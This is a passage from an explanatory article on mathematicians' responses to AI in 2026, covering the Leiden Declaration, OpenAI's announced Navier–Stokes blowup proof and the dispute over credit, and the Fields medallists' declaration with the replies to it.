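Bachman's main objection is that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. Insisting on human authors and journal articles preserves the way mathematicians work now, but gives little guidance on what to do with a correct proof that no human can understand. In June, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open, he imagined that its shortest proof might be 10 billion lines long. A machine might find and check such a proof, but nobody could read it in a lifetime. The group asks for human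 descriptions of central arguments, which would help with many AI proofs but perhaps not with one that long.

The request to companies is modest because, as the group acknowledges, mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. The Fields medallists wrote their September declaration faster and with less consultation, and addressed the companies more directly.

### Support and criticism

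The declaration had a little over 130 signatures when it came out, according to Gizmodo. Karthik Ganapathy, one of the 16, reported about 1,500 in early June in a message to colleagues, *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics*. Later that month, Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026) reported more than 2,300. By mid-November the list on the declaration's website had 4,443 names, so more than half had signed in the first month.

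The declaration's supporters had very different attitudes to AI. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who generally avoids reading AI-generated text, called it "a wonderful declaration, coming at the right time". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalisation, called it a well-thought-through response. Vanessa Evers, who directs the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science, signed because she thought the text protected trust and creativity while staying open to AI. A doctoral student in France signed and commented that they rejected AI altogether because of its environmental impact, the treatment of workers and the use of other people's data.

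Tao's only regret, which he expressed in a comment with his signature, was that mathematicians had not started discussing these questions systematically years ago. A reader copied the comment into a forum thread started by zvr, where another reader quoted John Baez, a mathematical physicist who supported the declaration but thought the current system of incentives was seriously flawed. Gowers, who has a similar reservation, says he has benefited hugely from a system that rewards a few people generously and neglects others whose less visible work is essential.

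Only individuals can sign, and the Leiden Declaration's *About this website* makes clear that a signatory's affiliation does not imply support from an employer. The organisers list institutions separately on the Leiden Declaration's *News* (2026) page. Besides the International Mathematical Union, they include:

- the mathematical societies of Mexico, Turkey and Norway
- the Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest
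- the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, which endorsed the declaration on 24 July

The journal *Nature* also endorsed it "wholeheartedly" in an editorial. Oxford University and the London Mathematical Society appear in a separate list of bodies that published announcements about it.

The European Mathematical Society decided not to endorse the Leiden Declaration. In a notice of 5 August with the same title as the declaration, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, its executive committee called the declaration valuable but wanted the discussion to give more attention to the opportunities AI might create. The committee also noted that AI's role was changing quickly. The Edinburgh Mathematical Society, which has the same initials, had welcomed the declaration in June.

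OpenAI also responded when it announced its ten results on 1 August, expressing "deep respect and understanding" for people concerned about AI's impact on mathematics, including those who had signed the declaration.

### From principles to practice

So far, institutions have discussed the recommendations more than they have turned them into rules. From 22 September to 17 November, the Fields Institute in Toronto held online panels, each on two or three recommendations. Its announcement, *Engaging with the Leiden Declaration*, says that the recommendations are general principles and that somebody still has to work out what they mean for referee reports, joint papers and classrooms.

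The leaders of AIM, a Dutch national group on AI and mathematics, produced a draft plan on 27 November, Brune and van Erven's *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (2026). Like the Leiden group, they want people to remain responsible for understanding a result and standing behind its correctness. They presented the draft for discussion at AIM's *AI4Math Workshop* (2026) in Amsterdam on 4 December, so it is not yet a policy. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has gone further and recommended how companies should release AI results.

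Disclosure is the easiest recommendation to follow, but if it became more common, it would be hard to credit the declaration, because many journals and publishers already had guidelines on it. In the International Mathematical Union's July newsletter, for example, the leaders of the Union's Committee for Women in Mathematics state at the end of their report that they used AI for language editing and proofreading.

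## The Navier–Stokes solution and the dispute over credit, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the second Millennium Prize Problem to be solved and the first solved by a machine. About twelve hours earlier, two mathematicians had published closely related results, and one of them had also published an unflattering account of how OpenAI had treated them.

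### The equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They date from the nineteenth century, and people use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. For a fluid that nobody can compress, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (high for honey, low for water), and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller.

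The first equation is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration. It has two terms because a parcel can speed up when the flow around it changes with time or when it drifts to a place where the flow is faster, as water does on entering a narrow stretch of river. On the right, the pressure term is the force that pushes fluid from high pressure towards low, and the viscosity term is friction, which evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parcels. The second equation means that fluid flows out of any small region as fast as it flows in.

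The difficulty comes from the term (u · ∇)u, which contains the velocity twice. In an eddy of width ℓ and speed U, that term is roughly U²/ℓ, while friction is roughly νU/ℓ². Friction therefore dominates when Uℓ is much smaller than ν, which is why small eddies usually die out. But if an eddy's speed rose faster than its width shrank, Uℓ would grow and friction might never dominate. The speed could then become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or a blowup.

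No real fluid can do this, because fluids are made of molecules. A blowup would be a failure of the equations, which treat the fluid as continuous at every scale.

### Four ways to win the prize

In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but he could not show that a flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps or kinks, stays smooth. The prize is for settling that question. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, written by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

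| | Fluid fills all of space | Fluid repeats in identical boxes |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, a smooth flow always stays smooth | A | B |
| Some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown | C | D |

A and C could both be true, because flows might always stay smooth without an external force and still break down under a carefully chosen one.

For a long time hardly anyone expected a breakdown. Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes". Opinion began to shift after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blowup inside a cylinder for the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids. The problem was still open in June 2026, when Javier Gómez-Serrano gave the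 lecture behind *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), but he said that the field had made major conceptual progress.

### What OpenAI's model proved

The model proved C, and D follows from the same construction. The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that sets a fluid at rest in motion and drives its top speed to infinity at time 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

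If any force were allowed, this would be easy. We could choose any flow that becomes infinite, put it into the first equation, and define f as whatever makes the two sides equal. But f would normally become infinite too, so the force itself would be causing the breakdown. The model had to find a flow in which the other terms become infinite but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

Its flow is a vortex that gets thinner and faster. Let τ be the time left until the blowup, and h a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The core of the vortex then has

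- a radius of about τ^(1/2)
- a height of about τ^(1/2 − h)
- a speed of about τ^(−1/2 − h)

Speed times radius is about τ^(−h), which grows as τ shrinks, so the rotation slightly outpaces friction. When τ falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the core becomes ten times thinner and its speed rises slightly more than tenfold. Its volume shrinks nearly a thousandfold, so the energy in the core falls even though the speed rises.

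Fluid spirals into the core and speeds up, as skaters do when they pull in their arms, then escapes upwards and downwards. Far from the axis, the fluid circles more slowly the farther out it is, and needs no force to keep going. The difficulty is in the ring-shaped zone between the two, where the terms do not balance and the force needed to make up the difference becomes infinite at the moment of the blowup.

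The solution is to add ripples, which OpenAI calls pulses, to this zone. A ripple's velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the ripple can still carry rotation outwards because the fluid moving outwards spins slightly faster than the fluid moving inwards. This transfer acts on the vortex like a force, although it comes from the fluid itself.

The ripples grow by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of the vortex. This difference also shortens their wavelength until friction destroys them. An exponentially small outside force is enough to start each ripple.

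A ripple's effect is proportional to the square of its strength, which is never negative, so a ripple can push only one way. The construction therefore combines two families of ripples that push in different directions, and shapes the vortex so that the missing force always lies between those two directions. Further rounds of corrections make the remaining errors smaller and smaller near the blowup, and leave a smooth force.

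### How people checked it

GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean. The notes to OpenAI's code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, identify the formal theorems as statements C and D and give instructions for checking the proofs independently with a program called Comparator.

Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai then worked through the argument by hand. In September, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote the construction of the vortex in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, added a simpler model of its core, and called OpenAI's work "a major advance". *Part II* followed in November and covers the ripples. They claim no original contribution, but writing out someone else's proof at such length checks it more closely than most referees do. The two parts total well over 250 pages, compared with 166 for the original.

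The Clay Institute considers a solution only after publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize money.

Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that most experts leave the force, f, out when they write the problem down, because they assumed it made no difference, and that some might see the solution as a loophole. But Fefferman's description allows a force in C and D, so OpenAI's proof solves the prize problem as written. It does not answer what a fluid does without a force, which many specialists care about more. Tao had written the day before, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, that a blowup without forcing should also be possible.

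### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports the figures of 10,000 agents and 88 hours, but they measure different things. Many accounts combine them, as if 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours.

On 28 August OpenAI began training a new model. On 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. (Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives 28 August as the day the agents started work.) Some groups got statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others got C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

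A group of nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a supposedly easier problem and showed that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. It moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. It also switched to a newer version of the model when one became available.

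The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents on any of the problems. If the Euler solution took 50 of those hours, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted at most 38 hours. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for the whole effort. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. That is far more than the cost of about $200 per result that OpenAI had implied in August.

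Bubeck said the proof involved "very little human input". This may well be true of the mathematics, since by Bubeck's account nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. But people chose which problem to concentrate on, when to move the agents and what to show them. Without those choices, the agents might not have found the proof, or might have taken longer than 88 hours.

### The strategy from Madrid

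The idea of attacking the problem through the outside force predates these models. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University, developed it in a 2021 doctoral dissertation under Córdoba. Most specialists at the time used computer simulations to find a likely blowup and followed up with a proof, but Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba worked with pen and paper. They built a flow from infinitely many layers that are each harmless but together produce a singularity. By 2023 they had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was too rough to meet the prize conditions.

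About a year before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who published the Jacobian counterexample in July, began what they describe as a private collaboration to make the force smooth. They used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 15 August 2026 they succeeded for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids whose temperature varies.

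*Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing* gives an idea of the method. Cold, heavy fluid starts out above warm, light fluid. If some warm fluid moves up a little, it is surrounded by colder fluid and rises further. The same instability amplifies each layer of ripples, and each layer feeds a finer one.

By 22 August they had checked the Euler proof in Lean. Buckmaster called the first proof the models produced "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the pair planned to spend some weeks making the English version readable.

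### Two accounts of one weekend

On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, but the pair had solved Euler instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the rumours prompted the company's effort. People there were curious whether their own model could do the same.

On Sunday 6 September, after OpenAI finished the Lean check, Bubeck messaged Alpöge on the company's behalf. He promised the pair "all the academic accolades" and offered to share everything, including the prompts. He then spoke to Buckmaster by phone, and the accounts differ from this point on.

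Buckmaster says that OpenAI proposed a paper on Navier–Stokes with Buckmaster as the only author, and that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be left off. Buckmaster declined and warned that if OpenAI released its result as proposed, the public would hear what had happened. The reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", which Buckmaster took as a threat.

In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says the only authorship ever in question was that of OpenAI's own proof, which it seemed inappropriate for a competitor's employee to sign. Bubeck denies ever trying to take Alpöge's name off the pair's own results. Bubeck admits making the remark about Buckmaster's career, apologised for it as an "extremely poor choice of words", and says it was a response to a threat to spread unfounded accusations. Altman said everyone at OpenAI had acted with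 integrity.

No outsider has investigated the calls. Both sides agree that OpenAI offered Buckmaster a leading role on the Navier–Stokes paper and that Alpöge's employer was an obstacle. They disagree about which paper Bubeck was talking about and about the tone.

Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results just before midnight on 7 September, weeks earlier than they had wanted. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". In its announcement the next day, OpenAI recognised their priority for the forced Euler equations.

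### The drafts in Codex

The more serious question is whether OpenAI's model had learned from the pair's unpublished work. Throughout the project, they had put their drafts into Codex rather than ChatGPT. When Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, the company did not answer at first.

OpenAI has since said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before publication. It said it "cannot rule out" that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely. De-identifying data removes names and other personal details, but in mathematics it would leave the valuable part, the argument, intact. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web.

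OpenAI's standard terms allow for the possibility that it trained on the pair's data. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the company may train on what people type into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, while business accounts are exempt by default. The pair have not said publicly which kind they used. The dates also fit, because training began on 28 August, 13 days after the pair had their Euler proof. Buckmaster drew attention to that date in a Mastodon post reproduced in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). But this shows only that OpenAI could have used their data. In the statement published with the pair's results, Buckmaster accused nobody and reported not knowing whether OpenAI had done so.

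Comparing the proofs helps a little in judging the dispute. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's, while OpenAI says the two differ significantly. Lei and Ren know OpenAI's proof better than almost anyone and have no stake in the dispute. They say that Alpöge and Buckmaster, like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, build the blowup itself out of finer and finer layers of ripples, whereas in OpenAI's proof the vortex blows up and the ripples repair the force.

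The model therefore probably did not copy the pair's proof. It might still have picked up the hint that a smooth force was worth trying, but Fefferman's description, which OpenAI had given to the agents, and the papers from Madrid also contained that hint. OpenAI would have to publish its agents' logs and say what data it trained the model on to settle the matter.

*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) describes a wider problem of trust, in which researchers now have to ask whether they can safely develop an unpublished idea with a tool whose owner might compete with them.

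There is much less dispute over the credit due to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations discusses their work, but the historical section of at least one version of its Navier–Stokes manuscript omits them. Popular AI describes the manuscript as including them, so OpenAI may have revised it. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves", and said of Buckmaster, "I'm very happy for him".

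### The charge of research misconduct

A month earlier, OpenAI had faced a separate, harsher accusation over the ten results of 1 August. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints about two of them.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI's manuscript presented the argument as its own. Miller considered this effectively plagiarism, and "completely systematic". In the second complaint, about non-sofic groups, Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Those papers contradict OpenAI's claim that there had been no progress for at least a decade.

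The critics held OpenAI to the rule that any mathematician must cite the ideas they use and not exaggerate what is new. Fournier-Facio argued that OpenAI now takes part in high-level research and should meet the same standards. OpenAI replied that it already did, that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, and that it planned small updates to the paper. It also changed the wording of its announcement.

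That reply does not fully answer the complaint, because a correct proof can still fail to cite its sources. But "misconduct" is a strong word for what the article establishes. Universities normally reserve it for people who mislead others on purpose or recklessly, and Miller is the only person in the article who uses it. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. Still, failing to cite the source of a central argument is a serious fault. OpenAI could have avoided it by asking a few specialists to read the manuscript before releasing it.

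### Three days later

Terence Tao had been one of the best-known optimists about AI in mathematics, and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. On 9 September, the day after the announcement, he looked back with mixed feelings on "that infamous advertisement". According to Howlett, Tao wrote that the situation had become much worse, and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

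On Friday 11 September Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published their declaration against what they called a severe misalignment between the companies' goals and those of mathematics. It appeared three days after OpenAI's announcement, whereas the Leiden group had spent eight months on its text. Naomi Sweeting of MIT, an early signatory, told Howlett that the discontent had "been building for a while now", so Navier–Stokes probably prompted the medallists to act without being their only grievance.

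## The Fields medallists' declaration and the replies to it, September 2026

The 25 medallists agreed on the text after about a week of discussion among themselves. Tao regretted that they had no time to consult colleagues, as the Leiden group had done, but they thought the situation was too urgent to wait. On 11 September they published the declaration on its own website, on Tao's blog and, in French, in *Le Monde*.

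### Who signed

| Year of medal | First signatories |
|---|---|
| 1978 to 1990 | Pierre Deligne, Simon Donaldson, Shigefumi Mori |
| 1994 and 1998 | Pierre-Louis Lions, Efim Zelmanov, Maxim Kontsevich, Curt McMullen |
| 2006 | Andrei Okounkov, Terence Tao, Wendelin Werner |
| 2010 | Elon Lindenstrauss, Ngô Bảo Châu, Stanislav Smirnov, Cédric Villani |
| 2014 | Artur Avila, Manjul Bhargava, Martin Hairer |
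| 2018 | Caucher Birkar, Alessio Figalli, Peter Scholze |
| 2022 | Hugo Duminil-Copin, June Huh, James Maynard, Maryna Viazovska |
| 2026 | Yu Deng |

The list includes every winner from 2010 to 2022 except Maryam Mirzakhani, who died in 2017, and Akshay Venkatesh. Timothy Gowers, who won in 1998, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won in 2026, did not sign. (Gastineau (2026), in *Maths et IA*, implies that 28 medallists signed, three more than the list contains.)

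Tao (2026) welcomed further signatures on Mastodon and set no conditions on who could sign. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, counted more than 7,200 signatures by 16 September in the second of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The Leiden Declaration had collected a third as many over most of June. If the total did reach 8,000 in November, about nine in ten people signed within the first five days, about a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Many were probably reacting to that dispute as much as to the wording of the medallists' declaration.

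The board of the French Mathematical Society wrote a separate, harsher statement. According to Manach, it criticised OpenAI's latest announcements for plundering the literature, their energy use and treating mathematics as a noticeboard for bounty hunters.

### No ban and no rules

In AI research, "misalignment" usually means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The medallists apply the word to AI companies, arguing that the companies want different things from mathematics than mathematicians do and are harming the field by pursuing their own goals.

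The medallists do not dispute the results. They write that models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics" and that AI could enhance and speed up genuine mathematical study. Their declaration does not name any company or mention Navier–Stokes. It does not ask anyone to stop developing or using AI, and it proposes no waiting period before an announcement, no standard for citations and no limit on training data. The Leiden group, by contrast, had made 23 recommendations. Mathematicians who wanted a more binding commitment could join the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies.

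Press summaries were often more dramatic than the declaration. A Chinese headline in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发出警告* (黎, 2026) stated that AI is ruining mathematics, and Howlett wrote of an "AI invasion". The Spanish news agency EFE's report in ABC Color, *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026), was closer to the declaration and described a clash between the companies' goals and those of mathematicians.

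The medallists see a "general threat to intellectual work" and expect their profession to have to adapt, but they do not predict that mathematicians will lose their jobs. They fear that people will stop understanding mathematics while the number of proved theorems goes up, and they think this depends on how people use AI. The usual summary, "AI threatens the profession", is therefore about half right. *Appello delle medaglie Fields*, Maddmaths!'s Italian translation, gives the purpose as raising awareness and starting a discussion, which fits because the declaration makes no demands.

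### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

The medallists start from the claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A proxy is something we measure because what we care about is hard to measure. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, which works until pupils find ways to get marks without learning. In their view, solving a famous problem used to require new insight, so a solution was good evidence that somebody had gained some, but a model can now produce a solution that nobody has learned from.

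Mathematicians held this view long before language models existed. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, cites a famous essay from three decades ago in which the geometer William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. Tao took up the theme in July, in the congress lecture where he complained about unreported failures. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he suggests assuming that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and then asking what mathematicians' goals are.

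David Bessis, a former research mathematician, gives an example from his own work in *The fall of the theorem economy*, where he calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove". The proof takes a few pages once the preliminaries are in place, and those mostly consist of rewriting a dozen old papers with slightly more general axioms. The hard part was seeing that this was worth doing, and someone counting theorems or measuring the difficulty of proofs would miss it.

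Daniel Litt, who had admired the unit-distance disproof in May, gives a shorter argument in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026). He points out that a computer could apply the rules of logic blindly to the axioms and produce true theorems forever. Nearly all of them would be useless to mathematicians, so proving theorems cannot be the goal in itself. This is convincing, but someone who cares about the answers to a few particular hard questions could accept all of it and still not put understanding first.

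Gowers leans towards that position. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems because they lead to understanding. He had made the same point about 25 years earlier in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both, and worries that the medallists are telling many colleagues, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He feels close to Tsimerman, who Quanta Magazine (2026) says is known as one of the most talented problem solvers of his generation. Litt also sees no agreement among mathematicians on their goals, and writes that some think of mathematics as play or poetry.

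Gowers disclosed that he had contacts at OpenAI, early access to some models and free use of others. The company had never paid him. His research interests would have given him a reason to sign. His group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models had just removed one of the main motivations for that work.

The medallists could reply that a profession's purpose can differ from the motives of many of its members. A reporter may work for the thrill of a scoop, but newspapers exist to inform people. Taxpayers who fund mathematics presumably want knowledge that people can use and teach, whether or not the person who found it wanted only the solution. Gowers partly anticipates this reply, since he suspects that most signatories care more about collective understanding than about individual motives.

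That defends the premise, though not the wording. The medallists call understanding "the primary goal" without arguing for it, though some of their audience disagrees. Gowers's spectrum also makes the situation look worse in one respect, because mathematicians who want to be the first to solve a problem lose that chance once a machine solves it, while those who want to understand the theorem can still do so. Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis and says he only wants to offer a slightly different analysis.

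### Two old problems

The medallists write that solving a famous problem has been "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". We can try this out on problems that people solved before modern AI. A good case for the medallists concerns the number

ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + 1/4³ + … ≈ 1.2020569

In the eighteenth century, Euler showed that the same sum with squares instead of cubes equals π²/6. No one has found a comparable formula for cubes. Nobody could even prove that ζ(3) is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of two whole numbers, until Roger Apéry did in 1978.

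Apéry found a sequence of fractions that approach ζ(3) remarkably fast. It includes 6/5 = 1.2 and then 351/292 ≈ 1.202055. We can write the nth fraction as aₙ/bₙ, where bₙ is a whole number and aₙ may itself be a fraction. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The quantity bₙζ(3) − aₙ is never exactly zero, but it gets about 34 times smaller with each step.
2. Multiplying aₙ by a certain whole number Dₙ clears its denominator. In the long run, Dₙ gets only about 20 times larger with each step.
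3. Since 20 is less than 34, the product Dₙ(bₙζ(3) − aₙ) still shrinks towards zero.
4. If ζ(3) were p/q, then q times this product would always be a whole number. It would also shrink towards zero without reaching it, which is impossible because no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof was valuable for its method, since the conclusion surprised hardly anyone and few other theorems need it. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, has drawn inspiration from the proof for over 30 years. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026), he says that what inspired him was its hints at a deeper connection between certain functions and arithmetic, not its conclusion. In 2024, he and two colleagues used ideas that go back to Apéry to prove that another such sum, 1 − 1/2² + 1/4² − 1/5² + 1/7² − …, is irrational.

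Lander and Parkin refuted Euler's conjecture about fifth powers in 1966, in a paper two sentences long. A computer had searched through possible sums until it found a counterexample, which settled the question with very little explanation and no new method. The conjecture also covered fourth powers, but Noam Elkies refuted that case in the 1980s using the theory of elliptic curves, and his approach shows that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

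So a solution was never a certain sign of insight, even when people found it. How much others learned from it depended on the method. We can't estimate from two hand-picked examples how often each kind of outcome occurs, but they suggest that mathematicians are right to separate the answer from the method.

The same distinction makes it harder to dismiss all AI solutions. The unit-distance disproof used ideas from number theory that others soon built on, so it resembled Elkies's counterexample more than Lander and Parkin's.

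### Famous problems as benchmarks

AI companies compare their models using standard sets of tasks called benchmarks. A famous open problem makes an attractive benchmark because everybody can see that the answer was not in the training data, and newspapers will report a solution. The medallists object that this pursues a proxy instead of the real goal, and they warn that mass-produced "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground". They do not explain in detail how a correct theorem could do damage.

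The classification of finite simple groups suggests one way. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, roughly as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to list them all, and in 1983 he declared it complete, although one case took another two decades. Calegari regards the classification as a huge success that was also in some ways a failure, because interest in the subject declined once the famous problem was solved. Rich questions remained, such as why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists.

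No AI was involved, so the danger is not new. But AI could increase its scale if models solved the central problems of many fields within a few months. Calegari thinks mathematicians can prevent the damage by refusing to declare a subject finished. He compares the belief that solving every problem in a research programme would "solve" number theory to the belief that the periodic table solved chemistry.

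Doğan found the complaint about misaligned goals naive. Corporations have commercial objectives, Doğan argued, and nobody had reason to expect otherwise, least of all mathematicians such as Tao who had encouraged colleagues to work with AI. This is true, but an objection to predictable conduct can still be reasonable. People who live downstream of a factory know that it is run for profit, and they can still ask its owners to keep waste out of the river.

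Doğan's second and more damaging point is that universities and journals had themselves rewarded the production of papers for decades. Doğan writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Collas (2026), a mathematician in Kyoto, had made a related argument in August. He calls understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue, and he does not think the confusion between the two began with AI.

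Counting papers was a tolerable proxy when each one took months of thought, because the author nearly always learned something from writing it. That is a partial defence, but not a reason to keep the old rewards now that AI removes the link between writing a paper and learning from it. The medallists, who include some of the most influential people in the field, proposed no alternative.

In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) also blames mathematicians for the benchmark, since they chose the Millennium problems, attached a million dollars to each, and did not exclude computers. He asks why the money should not instead pay people to look for solutions, if that work is what counts. He adds that nobody complained until a machine succeeded, and that mathematicians did not lament when Perelman solved the Poincaré conjecture.

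He is wrong that nobody complained, since the Leiden group had objected to company announcements three months earlier. Perelman is a better example for him than it may seem, because Perelman's papers were so terse that other mathematicians spent about three years filling in the details, and Lei and Ren have done similar work for OpenAI's proof. But Perelman also travelled to the United States to lecture on his proof and answer questions, and his methods opened up new work in geometry. The medallists would presumably have much less to complain about if companies did the same.

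Gans suspects that any benefits from working on Navier–Stokes have run out after more than 150 years. That seems unlikely, because Luis Martínez-Zoroa's strategy of attacking the problem through the outside force dates only from 2021.

### Who keeps an idea alive

The medallists also worry about the slow work of discussing, simplifying and teaching a new idea. Without people willing to do it, they write, ideas that come from AI "would never become fully alive". Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* describes a talk in which Tao divided work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion. Models can increasingly generate proofs, and Lean can do much of the verification. Digestion, in which people turn a correct argument into something they understand, is the slow part. Gastineau notes that researchers often use the word "digestion", and argues that companies break the chain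 of knowledge each time they publish results in rough form.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections "will not age well". In his reply, the first of the two on Proofs and Prompts, he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what mathematicians count as understanding, or even as a proof, has changed before. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, followed by numerical algorithms and proofs that rely on computers. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

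Nguyen also observes that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested. They are experts in only part of the mathematics they use, so using a machine's formally verified theorem should be no worse than using a colleague's. If many mathematicians are needed to interpret an AI system's output, that may help them decide what is worth understanding. Anyone who believes mathematical truths exist independently of us should be glad to learn more of them, even without understanding why they hold.

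This leaves out the difference between one person not understanding a proof and nobody understanding it. A number theorist who cites a theorem from geometry without having read the proof can usually find someone who has. That person can explain where the argument would fail under weaker assumptions, and whether the method would work on a neighbouring problem. There may be no such person for an undigested machine proof, and Lean can guarantee only that the theorem is true.

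Nguyen compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now done by satellite, a change nobody regrets. The comparison works for people who only want an answer, such as sailors who wanted to know their position or an engineer who may only want to know that a formula is safe to use. But it works less well for mathematicians who want to know why a statement is true. Besides, the engineers who designed satellite navigation understood it thoroughly.

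The medallists may still be too pessimistic about what AI can contribute. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects people to find ways of using AI to produce and teach mathematical understanding, and Doğan similarly doubts that models will improve only at proving theorems. Litt argues that even if a machine could write beautiful explanations and ask good questions, mathematicians would still have work, because people would have to read the explanations to understand them. That part of the medallists' premise holds however good the models become, but their claim that only people can write up and simplify the ideas might not.

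### Haste and missing citations

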